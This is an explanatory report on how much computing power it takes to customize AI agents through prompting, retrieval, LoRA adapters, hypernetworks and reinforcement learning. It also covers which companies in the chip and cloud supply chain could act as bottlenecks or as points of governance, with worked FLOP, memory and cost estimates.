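# The computing power needed to fine-tune large numbers of customized AI agents, and who controls it

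## What customizing an AI agent involves and who supplies the parts

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, calendar or mailbox. People and firms customize agents to suit a particular owner. For example, a lawyer may want drafts in the office's style, and a shop may want answers that follow its returns policy. Some methods leave the model unchanged and give it instructions or documents to consult. Others change the model itself by training it further on the owner's material. Both this training and the resulting agent run on specialized chips. A few companies design these chips, and a few, including some of the designers, own most of them.

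How far this kind of customization can spread, and who could stop it, depends on how much computation it takes, who holds the hardware, and what the holders can do with that position. These factors depend on each other. The owners of large data centres have little say over work that fits on a gaming computer, but a good deal over work that needs machines only a handful of firms possess.

### Models, weights and tokens

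The model at the centre of an agent is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units connected to each other. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight, and even a small language model has several billion weights. Training means feeding the network examples and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English; the ratio differs in other languages.

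Most of the computation in training goes into the first stage, pre-training, in which the developer trains the network on a huge and varied body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than a hundred experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and the resources to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A lighter stage, post-training, then refines the model. Bengio and colleagues call the product of pre-training the "base model", but a broader definition is more useful for customization: the shared, already trained model that the customized versions start from, which has usually gone through post-training as well.

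Inference means running a trained model to produce output, without changing its weights. A chatbot's reply may take only one round of inference, but an agent goes through many. The model writes the next step, and the surrounding software, called scaffolding, carries it out, for example by searching a mailbox. The software then returns the result to the model as text for the next round. Each round adds tokens, so an agent can use far more computation than a chatbot that runs on the same model.

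### An assistant trained on its owner's emails

Fine-tuning continues the training that a model's developer began, using a much smaller set of data. In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) built a working assistant that drafts emails in its owner's style. They started with the owner's sent mail and base models small enough for a home computer, including a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights.

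The assistant has to turn a short request into a full email, but an archive of sent mail contains only the emails. So the team first had a model read each email and write an instruction that might have produced it. Then they trained the assistant to produce each email from its instruction. Fewer than 100 emails were enough for a convincing imitation of the writer, and the training usually took under an hour.

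Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight in a model, is beyond most home computers. By the Panza team's figures, it takes more than 60 gigabytes of memory on the chip for a model with seven billion weights, and the strong gaming card they had in mind has 24. They stayed under that limit by training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a base model. Training changes only the extra weights. The most common way to make an adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which uses a technique from matrix algebra to keep the set small. Panza worked best with a related method that adds a second set of scattered corrections. An adapter works only with its own base model because it is trained to adjust that model's particular weights.

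For everyday use, the team ran the tuned model on a MacBook. It produced about 16 tokens a second, so an average email of roughly 100 tokens, or 75 words, took a little over six seconds. Privacy was a major reason for keeping everything local. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that most people would not agree to share material as personal as an email archive, even if a provider promised to protect it.

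This is good evidence that giving a small model one person's style takes little computing power, but much weaker evidence about agents. Panza drafts one email when its owner asks for one. It does not go through the inbox, decide what needs an answer, check the calendar and send the reply. Teaching a model to do that work well over many steps is a different kind of training, and the hour on a gaming card can't be used to estimate how much computing power it needs.

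### From the chip designer to the user

Most people will not tune a model at home. If the owner of the mailbox instead subscribes to an assistant from a firm that offers to train it on past emails, the service depends on a chain of companies, most of which the owner will never hear of.

The hardware supply chain begins with a chip designer, most often Nvidia. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. Most of the designers don't own factories for these chips, so they send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory, and on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only ASML can build these machines.

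A data-centre owner buys the finished chips, mounts them in racks and provides power, cooling and networking. A cloud provider rents out time on them over the internet. The model developer supplies the base model. A tuning service takes the emails, runs the fine-tuning and produces the adapter. The application firm makes the software that connects the tuned model to the mailbox and shows the drafts, and it is usually the only company whose name the user sees.

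Economists tend to divide the supply chain into fewer layers. Gambacorta and Shreeti count five in *The AI Supply Chain*: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (a common name for large general-purpose models) and applications. They don't give tuning its own layer, and a model developer or cloud provider can easily offer it as an additional service. Tuning should be considered separately for customized agents, because the tuning service handles both the owner's data and the changed weights.

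The assistant needs some of these suppliers once and others every day, and that decides how much a supplier can achieve by walking away.

| Role | What it contributes | When the email assistant needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The processor and the software that drives it | Before the data centre opens, and again when the chips wear out or fall behind |
| Data-centre owner | Working chips, power, cooling, networking | During tuning and at every use |
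| Cloud provider | Rented time on the chips | During tuning and at every use |
| Model developer | The base model | Once, if anyone can download the weights; at every use, if the developer keeps them |
| Tuning service | The fine-tuning run and the adapter | During tuning; at every use, if it also runs the tuned model |
| Application firm | The connection to the mailbox, the tools, the screen | At every use |
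| User | The emails and the requests | At every use |

One company often appears in several rows, and Google appears in nearly all of them. It designs its own chips (the TPU series), owns data centres, rents out capacity, trains the Gemini models and runs Gmail, the mail service that the Panza team's browser extension works with. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips, own data centres and rent out capacity. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* notes that such in-house chips have typically been available only through each firm's own cloud, so a customer who builds on them depends on the same firm for both chips and cloud.

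The largest data-centre owners are usually called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists the American ones as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and reports that together they own over 70% of the world's AI computing power and that all except Meta rent part of it to others. The OECD uses the word only for the cloud businesses of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so market shares from the two sources may cover different companies.

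Model developers often own little hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic train models and sell applications to the public, but they mostly rent the chips they use. Smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius only rent out AI computing. They may also have close ties to their suppliers. The OECD reports that Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and has committed until 2032 to buying any capacity CoreWeave fails to sell. A customer who leaves a hyperscaler for a specialist cloud may therefore still depend on the same chip designer.

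### Measuring computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP measure the total work in a fine-tuning run, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a chip. People confuse the two units because their abbreviations look alike.

Analysts usually add up chips of different speeds by converting them to H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia processor released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026) divides the highest number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An 8-bit operation uses numbers that are eight binary digits long, and halving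 the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

The H100-equivalent thus measures capacity. The amount of work done is that capacity multiplied by the running time and by the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, which is always below one.

Epoch AI cautions that H100-equivalents are based on each chip's peak 8-bit specification and do not track real performance exactly. How well a chip runs an agent also depends on its memory and on how fast it exchanges data with its neighbours, which the peak figure leaves out. Epoch AI's *AI chips* pages reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times. An analyst who counted only H100-equivalents would have badly underestimated the growth in the number of agents the hardware could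 serve. The unit is good enough for comparing what two companies own, but it gives only a first approximation of how many customized agents a given fleet can run. That calculation needs figures for the particular chip and model.

### Bottlenecks and points of governance

Whoever holds the hardware may have two kinds of power, which discussions of AI policy often confuse. The holder may be a bottleneck, meaning a supplier whose refusal stops the activity. It may also be a point of governance, meaning a supplier through which a government or another rule-maker can enforce rules.

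Heim, Fist and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), argue for governing AI through the companies that rent out computing power. They say such a company can protect its customers' models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify who customers are and broadly what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. They compare these companies to airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and to banks, which have similar duties under anti-money-laundering rules.

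The airline example also shows why a point of governance need not be a bottleneck. A traveller whom one carrier turns away can usually book with another, but a rule about who may fly still works if it binds every carrier. Cloud providers are in a similar position with the email assistant. If one provider refused to serve its owner, the owner would be inconvenienced but could take the adapter and a downloadable base model to a competitor. A duty on all providers would be harder to avoid, though Heim and colleagues concede that it would have to apply across countries, since customers can otherwise move their work to a place with laxer rules.

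ASML is a bottleneck for new hardware because nobody can make leading AI chips without its machines. But it cannot enforce a rule about how anyone tunes an email assistant. It cannot see what people do with chips in data centres, and existing chips would keep running if it stopped deliveries. The United States and several allies do restrict exports of its machines, which limits where advanced chips can be made. Whether a company is a bottleneck or a point of governance therefore depends on the activity, and an analyst should name the activity before using either term.

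Some developers supply both the model and the computing power. They keep the weights private and tune and run customized versions only on their own service, so they can see what each customer asks for and can end the arrangement. But once Meta has released a model's weights and someone has downloaded them, Meta can no longer block a version tuned on that person's laptop, and a government can't reach the user through Meta. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that someone with 50 to 100 leaked emails could therefore cheaply build a hard-to-trace imitation of the writer, without involving a cloud provider that might notice.

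It is unclear whether the proposal by Heim and colleagues covers tuning services. They limit it to companies whose customers decide what to run on the hardware and leave out services that offer ready-made models, though they say the same methods could help if governments wanted to regulate those too. A tuning service has features of both, because its customer supplies data and gets changed weights but may never use the chips directly. The size of the workload matters more than this distinction, because the proposal concerns workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. An hour of training on one person's emails would cost far less, wherever it took place.

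## Choosing a method: instructions, stored memory or changed weights

Tuning a small model on one person's emails can take less than an hour, but many customized agents need no tuning. An agent can often do what its owner wants after reading a page of instructions or looking up an old message. The only extra computation is then processing that text each time the model runs. The first step in estimating the computing power needed is therefore to determine whether the agent's weights have to change.

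### Six ways to customize an agent

The simplest method is to put written instructions, such as a rule never to promise a refund without asking, at the start of the text the model reads. A few sample emails can go there too. Both take up part of the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

Retrieval deals with material that is too long for the context window. Software keeps the owner's messages and notes in a searchable store, picks out the passages that best match the current request and adds them to the prompt. Many agents also write to the store, so it grows with use.

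The remaining methods change weights. Per-user adapters let all owners share one base model, while full fine-tuning leaves the provider with a separate copy of the model for every owner. Both usually work by imitation, in which training on good outputs makes similar outputs more likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. The changes can go into an adapter or the whole model. Another method uses a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, which can read a document or a few of the owner's examples and produce an adapter in one pass, without any training for that owner.

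| Method | What it stores | Cost at each use | What it does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Rules and a few examples, as text | The model reads them again every time | Habits that the owner can't put into words |
| Retrieval | Messages, notes and documents, as text | A search, and reading the passages it finds | Requests for which the search finds the wrong passage |
| Per-user adapter | Style, habits and some facts | No extra reading, but the provider must load the right adapter | Old facts, and facts that the owner never supplied |
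| Full fine-tuning | The same, spread over all the weights | No extra reading, but a separate model for each owner | Serving many owners cheaply |
| Reinforcement learning | Ways of acting that scored well | As for an adapter or a full copy | Tasks that nobody can score, or that the model never gets right |
| Generated adapter | The gist of a document or of some examples | As for a per-user adapter | Long documents and unusual people |

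*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) explains why most deployed agents keep their memory outside the model. If a user's birthday is stored in the weights, a developer can't easily find it, and deleting it is even harder. Adding a new fact also requires more training. With a text store, a developer can find, delete or add facts by searching and editing the text.

### What a personal adapter adds

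An early paper on personalized language models, *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), proposed giving each user an adapter, under the name One PEFT Per User (OPPU). PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. *PEFT-U* (Clarke, Heng and colleagues, 2024) released test tasks in which two people may want different outputs for the same input. A shared model that sees only the input can't satisfy both people, so personalized methods have the most to offer on tasks like these.

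*PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for OPPU, comparing it with several alternatives on the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. The comparison used six tasks from LaMP, a benchmark built from public records of what people wrote and how they rated things. Each task was tested on about 100 people, those with the longest histories. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for the three writing tasks. These scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how far the model's words overlap with the person's own.

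| Task | Untuned model | Untuned model with retrieval | One adapter for everyone | OPPU | PerFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.191 | 0.207 |
| Titles of academic papers | 0.145 | 0.169 | 0.476 | 0.519 | 0.521 |
| Rewritten tweets | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.525 |

OPPU easily beats retrieval here, but most of the gain comes from training that isn't specific to the individual. For paper titles, the shared adapter added 0.33 to the untuned model's score, and OPPU's personal stage added another 0.04. The untuned model probably scored low mainly because it didn't produce titles in the expected form, which any user's data could have taught it. The personal stage helped more when the task was to tag films as a particular person would, raising accuracy from 48% to 60%. This fits the reasoning behind PEFT-U, since people disagree about films.

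PerFit, the team's own method, adds learned corrections to the signals that pass between the model's layers and leaves the weights unchanged. All users share one correction, and each user also has a personal one. PerFit equalled or beat OPPU on most measures with 92.3% fewer extra parameters on average. Each user's file is therefore much smaller, but the computation for training doesn't shrink in proportion, because the data still has to pass through the whole base model.

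*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues at Google, 2026) reports the same pattern in models small enough for a phone. A version of Gemma 3 with one billion weights wrote product reviews in the style of particular Amazon customers. On a scale of 0 to 100, it scored 23.1 without tuning, 33.1 with a shared adapter and 33.3 with a personal adapter. The personal adapter was at a disadvantage because it was trained on only eight examples for two steps. Even so, the two experiments suggest that a provider should try shared training before paying for personal training. The provider trains a shared adapter only once, but has to train a personal adapter for each customer.

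Another possible benefit of personal adapters is that they keep simulated people distinct from one another. Mind Lab, which also builds a system for training and serving adapters, tested this in *On the Scaling of PEFT* (2026). It filled an artificial social network with 128, 256 or 512 agents based on members of one game-development community. Each agent had an adapter trained on 80 past tweets, and all ran on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. Compared with agents on the unmodified model, which wrote no original posts, the agents with adapters held a wider range of opinions and formed 1.5 to 2.2 times as many communities.

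These results measure how varied the crowd was, from one run at each size. They don't show that an agent behaved like the person whose tweets it learned from. Mind Lab, Google and the PerFit team all used data from real people, but none of them had those people use a tuned model or judge its output.

### Facts and habits

An agent needs to know things about its owner as well as sound like them, and adapters are much worse at supplying the knowledge than the style. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared per-user adapters with retrieval over the same histories, mainly on Qwen3-4B. On style, measured by how well each version predicted further text by the same author, the adapter did better for all 50 authors. In a small blind test, a human rater preferred the adapter's writing in 79% of 30 comparisons.

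To test memory for facts, Deng used 50 invented users whose conversations another model had written. Some questions concerned things a user had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. The model correctly declined to answer these 99% of the time with retrieval, but 9% of the time with the adapter. The retrieval prompt included an instruction to decline when the search found nothing relevant, but the same instruction raised the adapter's figure only to 53%. An empty search result signals that the fact is missing, whereas a model relying on its weights has no such signal and fills the gap with something plausible.

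Even the style result disappeared when Deng repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B. The adapter predicted real product ratings correctly 31.5% of the time, while always guessing the most common rating would have scored 59.5%. Deng attributes the low score to the model not following the answer format, since forcing it to choose a digit from 1 to 5 raised accuracy to almost 100%. Accuracy that high is hard to believe for predictions of people's opinions, so the ratings test is weak evidence for either side.

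A better training method can make adapters competitive at recalling facts, at least for a while. In *Route to Remember* (2026), Fang, Yin and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, trained adapters for eight users in HaluMem, a benchmark with about a million tokens of generated conversation per user. The model with the adapter answers a question without seeing any of the conversation history. The unmodified model, which sees the recent history, then scores that answer token by token, and training brings the adapter's predictions closer to the unmodified model's.

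With these adapters, Qwen3.5-9B answered 59.9% of 1,438 questions correctly, compared with 51.9% when it had notes from the conversations in its context window and 47.8% with retrieval. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same material reached only 36.9%, so an adapter's accuracy can depend heavily on how it is trained.

Retrieval overtook the adapters after roughly 20 sessions. When Fang and colleagues repeated the questions after 80 sessions, the score had dropped to 32.4% with adapters but only to 40.1% with retrieval. The adapters also led the model to make up salaries and body weights for people who had never given them. The best result, 66.1%, came from a combination in which software checked each answer against the text store, and the unmodified model answered again from the stored text whenever the check failed.

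An adapter reduces how much an agent has to read at each use, but it can take a long time to save as much computing as was used to make it. By the team's token counts, an adapter breaks even after about 600 questions if the alternative is to put the history in the context window every time. If the alternative is retrieval, the figure is on the order of 100,000. An owner who asks 20 questions a day would reach 600 in a month and 100,000 in almost 14 years. An agent that consulted its memory 1,000 times a day would reach 100,000 in about 100 days. All these periods are underestimates, because the counts leave out the training pass.

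An adapter can also hold only a limited amount of information. In 263 runs with Qwen3 models, Mind Lab trained adapters to memorize simple entries and then tested them. Recall was nearly perfect up to about one token per 1,000 trained weights and collapsed beyond one token per 100. OPPU's personal adapters in the Llama 2 experiment had roughly four million weights, so by this measure each could reliably hold some 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 words. Memorizing an archive of 10,000 emails of 100 tokens each, a million tokens in total, would take an adapter with a billion weights. Learning a writing style is less demanding. Panza, the email assistant, needed fewer than 100 messages to imitate its owner.

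### Adapters produced in one pass

Hypernetworks move nearly all the training to a single run that the developer does in advance. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, describes one built for a version of Gemma 2 with two billion weights. The base model reads a document, and the hypernetwork turns the resulting activity in each layer into adapter weights. It handles a long document in chunks and joins the resulting adapters, so a longer document gets a larger adapter. Generating an adapter took under a second, while training one on the same document took between 40 seconds and several minutes.

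With the adapter, the model doesn't have to read the document again. For a text of 128,000 tokens, answering a question took over 12 gigabytes of extra memory with the text in the prompt and under 50 megabytes with the adapter. But the adapter loses some of the content. On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, the model reached 82.5% of the score it got by reading the passage. On two of three long-document tests, it reached only about half of the score it got by reading the document. Adapters also lowered scores on unrelated questions. When the document was a book chapter unrelated to the questions, the model scored about 28% lower with the adapter than with the chapter in its prompt. That would be a serious fault in an agent that handles many kinds of requests.

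The hypernetwork took five days to train on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and each new base model requires another run. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this retraining by carrying over at least about 90% of the hypernetwork from one base model to the next. It also gets the method working on DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, whereas earlier work had stopped at 14 billion. Given the correct text up to each point, the model predicted the next token of new documents 84.9% of the time with the adapter and 63.4% without it. The model without the adapter had only the earlier part of each document to go on, so these figures don't compare the adapter with putting the whole text in the prompt. The experiment shows that the content of a text can get into a very large model this way, but it did not include any agent tasks.

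The best evidence on personal style comes from the Google experiment, which also tested adapters generated by a hypernetwork. These adapters scored 34.1 on product reviews, one point above the shared adapter, and improved the result for 77% of people. When Augenstein and colleagues gave people adapters made from somebody else's reviews, the score fell below the shared adapter's, so the hypernetwork was using the personal examples. They warn that the hypernetwork will work badly for a person unlike anyone in its training data. Such a person would still need an individually trained adapter.

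### Whether better models make tuning unnecessary

Base models keep improving, and many developers expect this to remove the need for tuning. A stronger model follows written instructions more closely, and a longer context window holds more of the owner's history. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that collects reusable skills in an external store instead of retraining its weights. Owners can correct such records and move them to a new model. An adapter, by contrast, is useless without its base model, and a provider may stop offering tuning altogether, as OpenAI's closure of its tuning service shows.

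The results from Amazon support this view. Adapters outperformed notes in the context window by 9.4 percentage points on a model with four billion weights, 8.0 points at nine billion and 1.2 points at 27 billion. Three model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, but if it continues, adapters would have no advantage in factual recall on the much larger models behind leading commercial agents.

Supporters of tuning reply that an agent has to do more than recall facts. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) argues that an agent with a text memory can consult its experience but can't build it into the computation behind its decisions. Mind Lab reports that as a written library of skills grows, the prompts get longer and the agent still fails to use the right skill at the right moment. Owners may also have habits they have never thought of as rules, such as answering suppliers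 in two lines and worried clients at length. Hundreds of old emails in the prompt might convey the pattern, but the agent would have to read them at every round.

Some evidence from agents supports the reply. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same store of experience for both retrieval and training. The store held an agent's own attempts and a stronger model's demonstrations, on tasks that included shopping on a simulated website and doing household chores in a text-based world. An agent built on Qwen3-8B did better and used fewer tokens after training on this material than when it could only look the material up. For some skills, though, the trained agent still needed to look things up in the store.

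An adapter can also be more valuable on a larger model. When Mind Lab compared reinforcement learning runs of broadly similar cost, a model with 32 billion weights and a small adapter achieved 20.6% of the possible improvement on a mathematics contest, compared with 8.3% for a model with 1.5 billion weights, all of which were trained. Mind Lab notes that the comparison changed both the model and the method, so it can't separate their effects. In another test, an adapter raised the average score of a model with 235 billion weights on household tasks from 0.646 to 0.845. Every owner would want these skills, so they could all share one adapter.

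On present evidence, the sceptics are right that facts should be stored as text rather than trained into the weights. The case for training is stronger for skills and habits, but the evidence comes mostly from small models and from tasks that are the same for everybody. None of these experiments compared a leading model given one person's history in its prompt with the same model trained on that history, and asked that person which agent did the job better.

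### A procedure for deciding

The evidence suggests trying the cheap and reversible methods first.

1. Give the base model clear written instructions, run it on a few dozen real tasks and note what it gets wrong. If the results are good enough, no tuning is necessary.
2. Put any missing facts in a searchable store, especially if they change, have to be exact or may need deleting. Leave appointments in the calendar and documents in their folders, where the agent can look them up.
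3. If the agent still makes mistakes that most owners would object to, such as misusing a tool, train one adapter for everyone. Use imitation if there are good examples. Reinforcement learning suits tasks with a score, provided the base model already succeeds now and then, because otherwise there is no success to reinforce.
4. Consider a personal adapter if owners would want different outputs for the same input and the owner's past work shows the difference. Test it on fresh tasks against the shared adapter with some of the owner's examples in the prompt. If there are only a handful of examples, try a generated adapter, if a hypernetwork exists for the base model.
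5. Use full fine-tuning only if an adapter falls short because the base model lacks the ability altogether. Fang and colleagues found that it did no better than an adapter at storing a user's history.
6. Keep the text records until the tuned model has passed a test without them. Yang and colleagues do this skill by skill. They compare the tuned model without records to the untuned model with them, and remove records only if the tuned model scores above a fixed minimum and comes close enough to the other score. The test should include questions whose answers nobody ever recorded.

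An analyst can apply the same procedure to a whole population by estimating how many owners would need each method. Each personal adapter requires its own training run, while a shared adapter requires one run for all the owners who use it. Anyone who makes a forecast by multiplying the computing power needed for one personal adapter by a billion is assuming that instructions, retrieval and shared training will all be inadequate for a billion people, and should give evidence for that.

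## Calculating the computation needed to tune one agent

The computation needed to tune a model is the product of three numbers: the number of weights the model uses for each token, the number of tokens it processes during training, and the FLOP per weight per token. The first two vary enormously from one agent to the next, but the third is about 6 for full fine-tuning and about 4 for an adapter.

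### Why 6 FLOP per weight, and why 4 for an adapter

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A typical matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and each matrix turns that list into a new one. The chip multiplies each weight by a number from the list and adds the result to a running total. This forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight and is the only computation required for inference.

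Training adds a backward pass, which starts from the error in the model's output and works back through the layers. Each matrix needs two calculations in this pass. The first finds how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, a result the preceding layer needs for its own calculations. The second finds how the error depends on each weight, and therefore which way to change that weight. Each calculation takes another 2 FLOP per weight, which brings the total to 6.

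With an adapter, the original weights stay frozen, so they don't need the second calculation, but they still need the first because earlier layers also have adapters. A frozen weight therefore takes 4 FLOP per token, and each of the few new weights takes the full 6. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at a company that sells LoRA training, derives the same ratio, with an adapter taking slightly more than two-thirds as much computation per pass as full fine-tuning. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar saving in a small network that controls robots. Adapters cut the backward pass by 43–50%, compared with a predicted 50%, and added 0.6–7.3% to the forward pass.

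An adapter's saving per token carries over in full to the whole training run only if the adapter learns as much from each token as full fine-tuning does. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports training a model with 0.6 billion weights to the same standard by both methods. The adapters needed 1.13 to 1.56 times as many training steps, so they used 85–95% of the computation of full fine-tuning, compared with about 67% under the rule alone. Each figure comes from a single run, but they are a reason not to assume that adapters cut total computation by a third.

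Both rules leave out the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the text, so it is small for emails but can become large for an agent whose working history runs to 100,000 tokens.

### Counting the weights in an adapter

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the adapter's rank. Their product BA is the same size as W, so the two can be added. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter acts, and dividing it by r keeps the first training steps about equally large at every rank. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

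At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is one for every 128 of the 16.8 million in W. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, a rank-r adapter has (m + n)r weights. BA can change W in only 16 independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning can change it in 4,096.

Full fine-tuning of this one matrix takes about 101 million FLOP per token. LoRA takes 68 million, of which the adapter's weights account for less than a million, so halving the rank would save almost no computation. The proportions are similar across a whole model. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) count 43.6 million adapter weights at rank 16 for Qwen3 8B, which has eight billion weights.

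### Active parameters and memory

Many of the largest models have a mixture-of-experts design. Their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, has 384 experts and 1.04 trillion weights in total, but uses only 32.6 billion weights for any one token (Jiang, 2026, *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*). The formula uses this smaller number, known as the model's active parameters.

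Memory depends on the total number of weights, because the next token may need any of the experts. It also depends on the training method. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a widely used rule of thumb that full fine-tuning takes 16 gigabytes of memory per billion weights, or 16 bytes per weight. Two of these bytes hold the weight itself, and two more usually hold the gradient, which records how the error depends on the weight. The remaining 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients, which the standard optimizer, Adam, uses to choose how much to change the weight at each step.

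By this rule, a model with eight billion weights needs 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 on an H100. Engineers can reduce this. The training company Applied Compute stores the running averages at lower precision, which brings the total to 14 bytes per weight, and keeps 12 of those bytes in the server's ordinary memory. The Panza team's figure of just over 60 gigabytes for seven billion weights is about nine bytes per weight, so it is also based on lower precision than the rule.

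An adapter avoids most of this, because each frozen weight needs only the two bytes that store it. At rank 16, the eight-billion-weight model needs 16 gigabytes for the base and less than one for everything to do with the adapter, plus working space that grows with the length of the text. Li and colleagues report that LoRA cut the memory requirement for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is exactly two bytes per weight. Storing each frozen weight in four bits saves more memory, and has let researchers tune a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48-gigabyte chip.

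For the largest models, memory determines how many chips a run needs. At 16 bytes per weight, tuning Kimi K2 takes nearly 17 terabytes of memory. Jiang puts the minimum for full-parameter reinforcement learning on it at 288 A100s (older Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes each), with 256 for training and 32 for generating rollouts. Jiang's colleagues at Mind Lab used adapters to run reinforcement learning on the same model with 64 H800 chips, according to KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1*.

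*On the Scaling of PEFT* puts the saving at about 90% of the chips. By the FLOP rule, the computation in a training step falls by only a third, so most of the saving must come from using less memory and moving less data between chips. However, 64 chips is 22% of Jiang's minimum, a saving of only 78%, and an H800 is faster than an A100. The 90% figure presumably compares against a full-parameter setup that uses more than the minimum number of chips.

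### Three worked cases

Training time is the number of FLOP required divided by the speed the chip actually reaches. A reasonable figure for well-organized training on an H100 is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of the chip's peak at 16-bit precision.

| Case | Calculation | FLOP | H100 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for a model with 8 billion weights, 1 million tokens | 4 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 80 seconds |
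| Adapter for a model with 32 billion active parameters, 1 million tokens | 4 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 320 seconds |
| Reinforcement learning on the second model, 320 million tokens | 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3.2 × 10⁸) | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 43 hours |

A million tokens could be 10,000 short emails, or 1,000 that the model trains on ten times, because each pass over the data adds to the token count.

The second case assumes a model the size of Kimi K2, with a trillion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up two terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 25 H100s. The 320 seconds are therefore chip-seconds, the total across all the chips used. On 32 chips, the arithmetic would take ten seconds, and loading the weights could easily take longer.

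In the third case, the agent practises on 2,000 tasks and makes 16 attempts at each, which gives 32,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens. Generating a token takes a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training the adapter on it takes another 4. The total of 6 happens to equal the figure for full fine-tuning. The run takes 480 times as much computation as the second case.

The model tries each task 16 times so that the software can compare the attempts. In GRPO, the most common method of this kind, the software scores each attempt and subtracts the average score, so that training favours the attempts that scored above average. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, although the owner still pays for the 160,000 tokens.

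### Checking the estimates against prices and real runs

Companies sell both chip time and tuning, so their prices provide an outside check. In late November 2026, Together AI's *Pricing* page listed an H100 at $3.99 an hour, or $2.00 if the provider may take it back at any moment. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported when Tinker, Thinking Machines' tuning service, launched that it trains LoRA adapters on clusters the company runs itself. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists Tinker's prices per million tokens, with separate rates for generating text and for training on it.

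| Case | H100 rental at $3.99 | Tinker | Together AI's tuning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | $0.09 | $0.44 | $0.34, minimum charge $4 |
| 32 billion active parameters | $0.35 | $4.84 | $15, minimum charge $60 |
| Reinforcement learning | $170 | $3,306 | No price per token |

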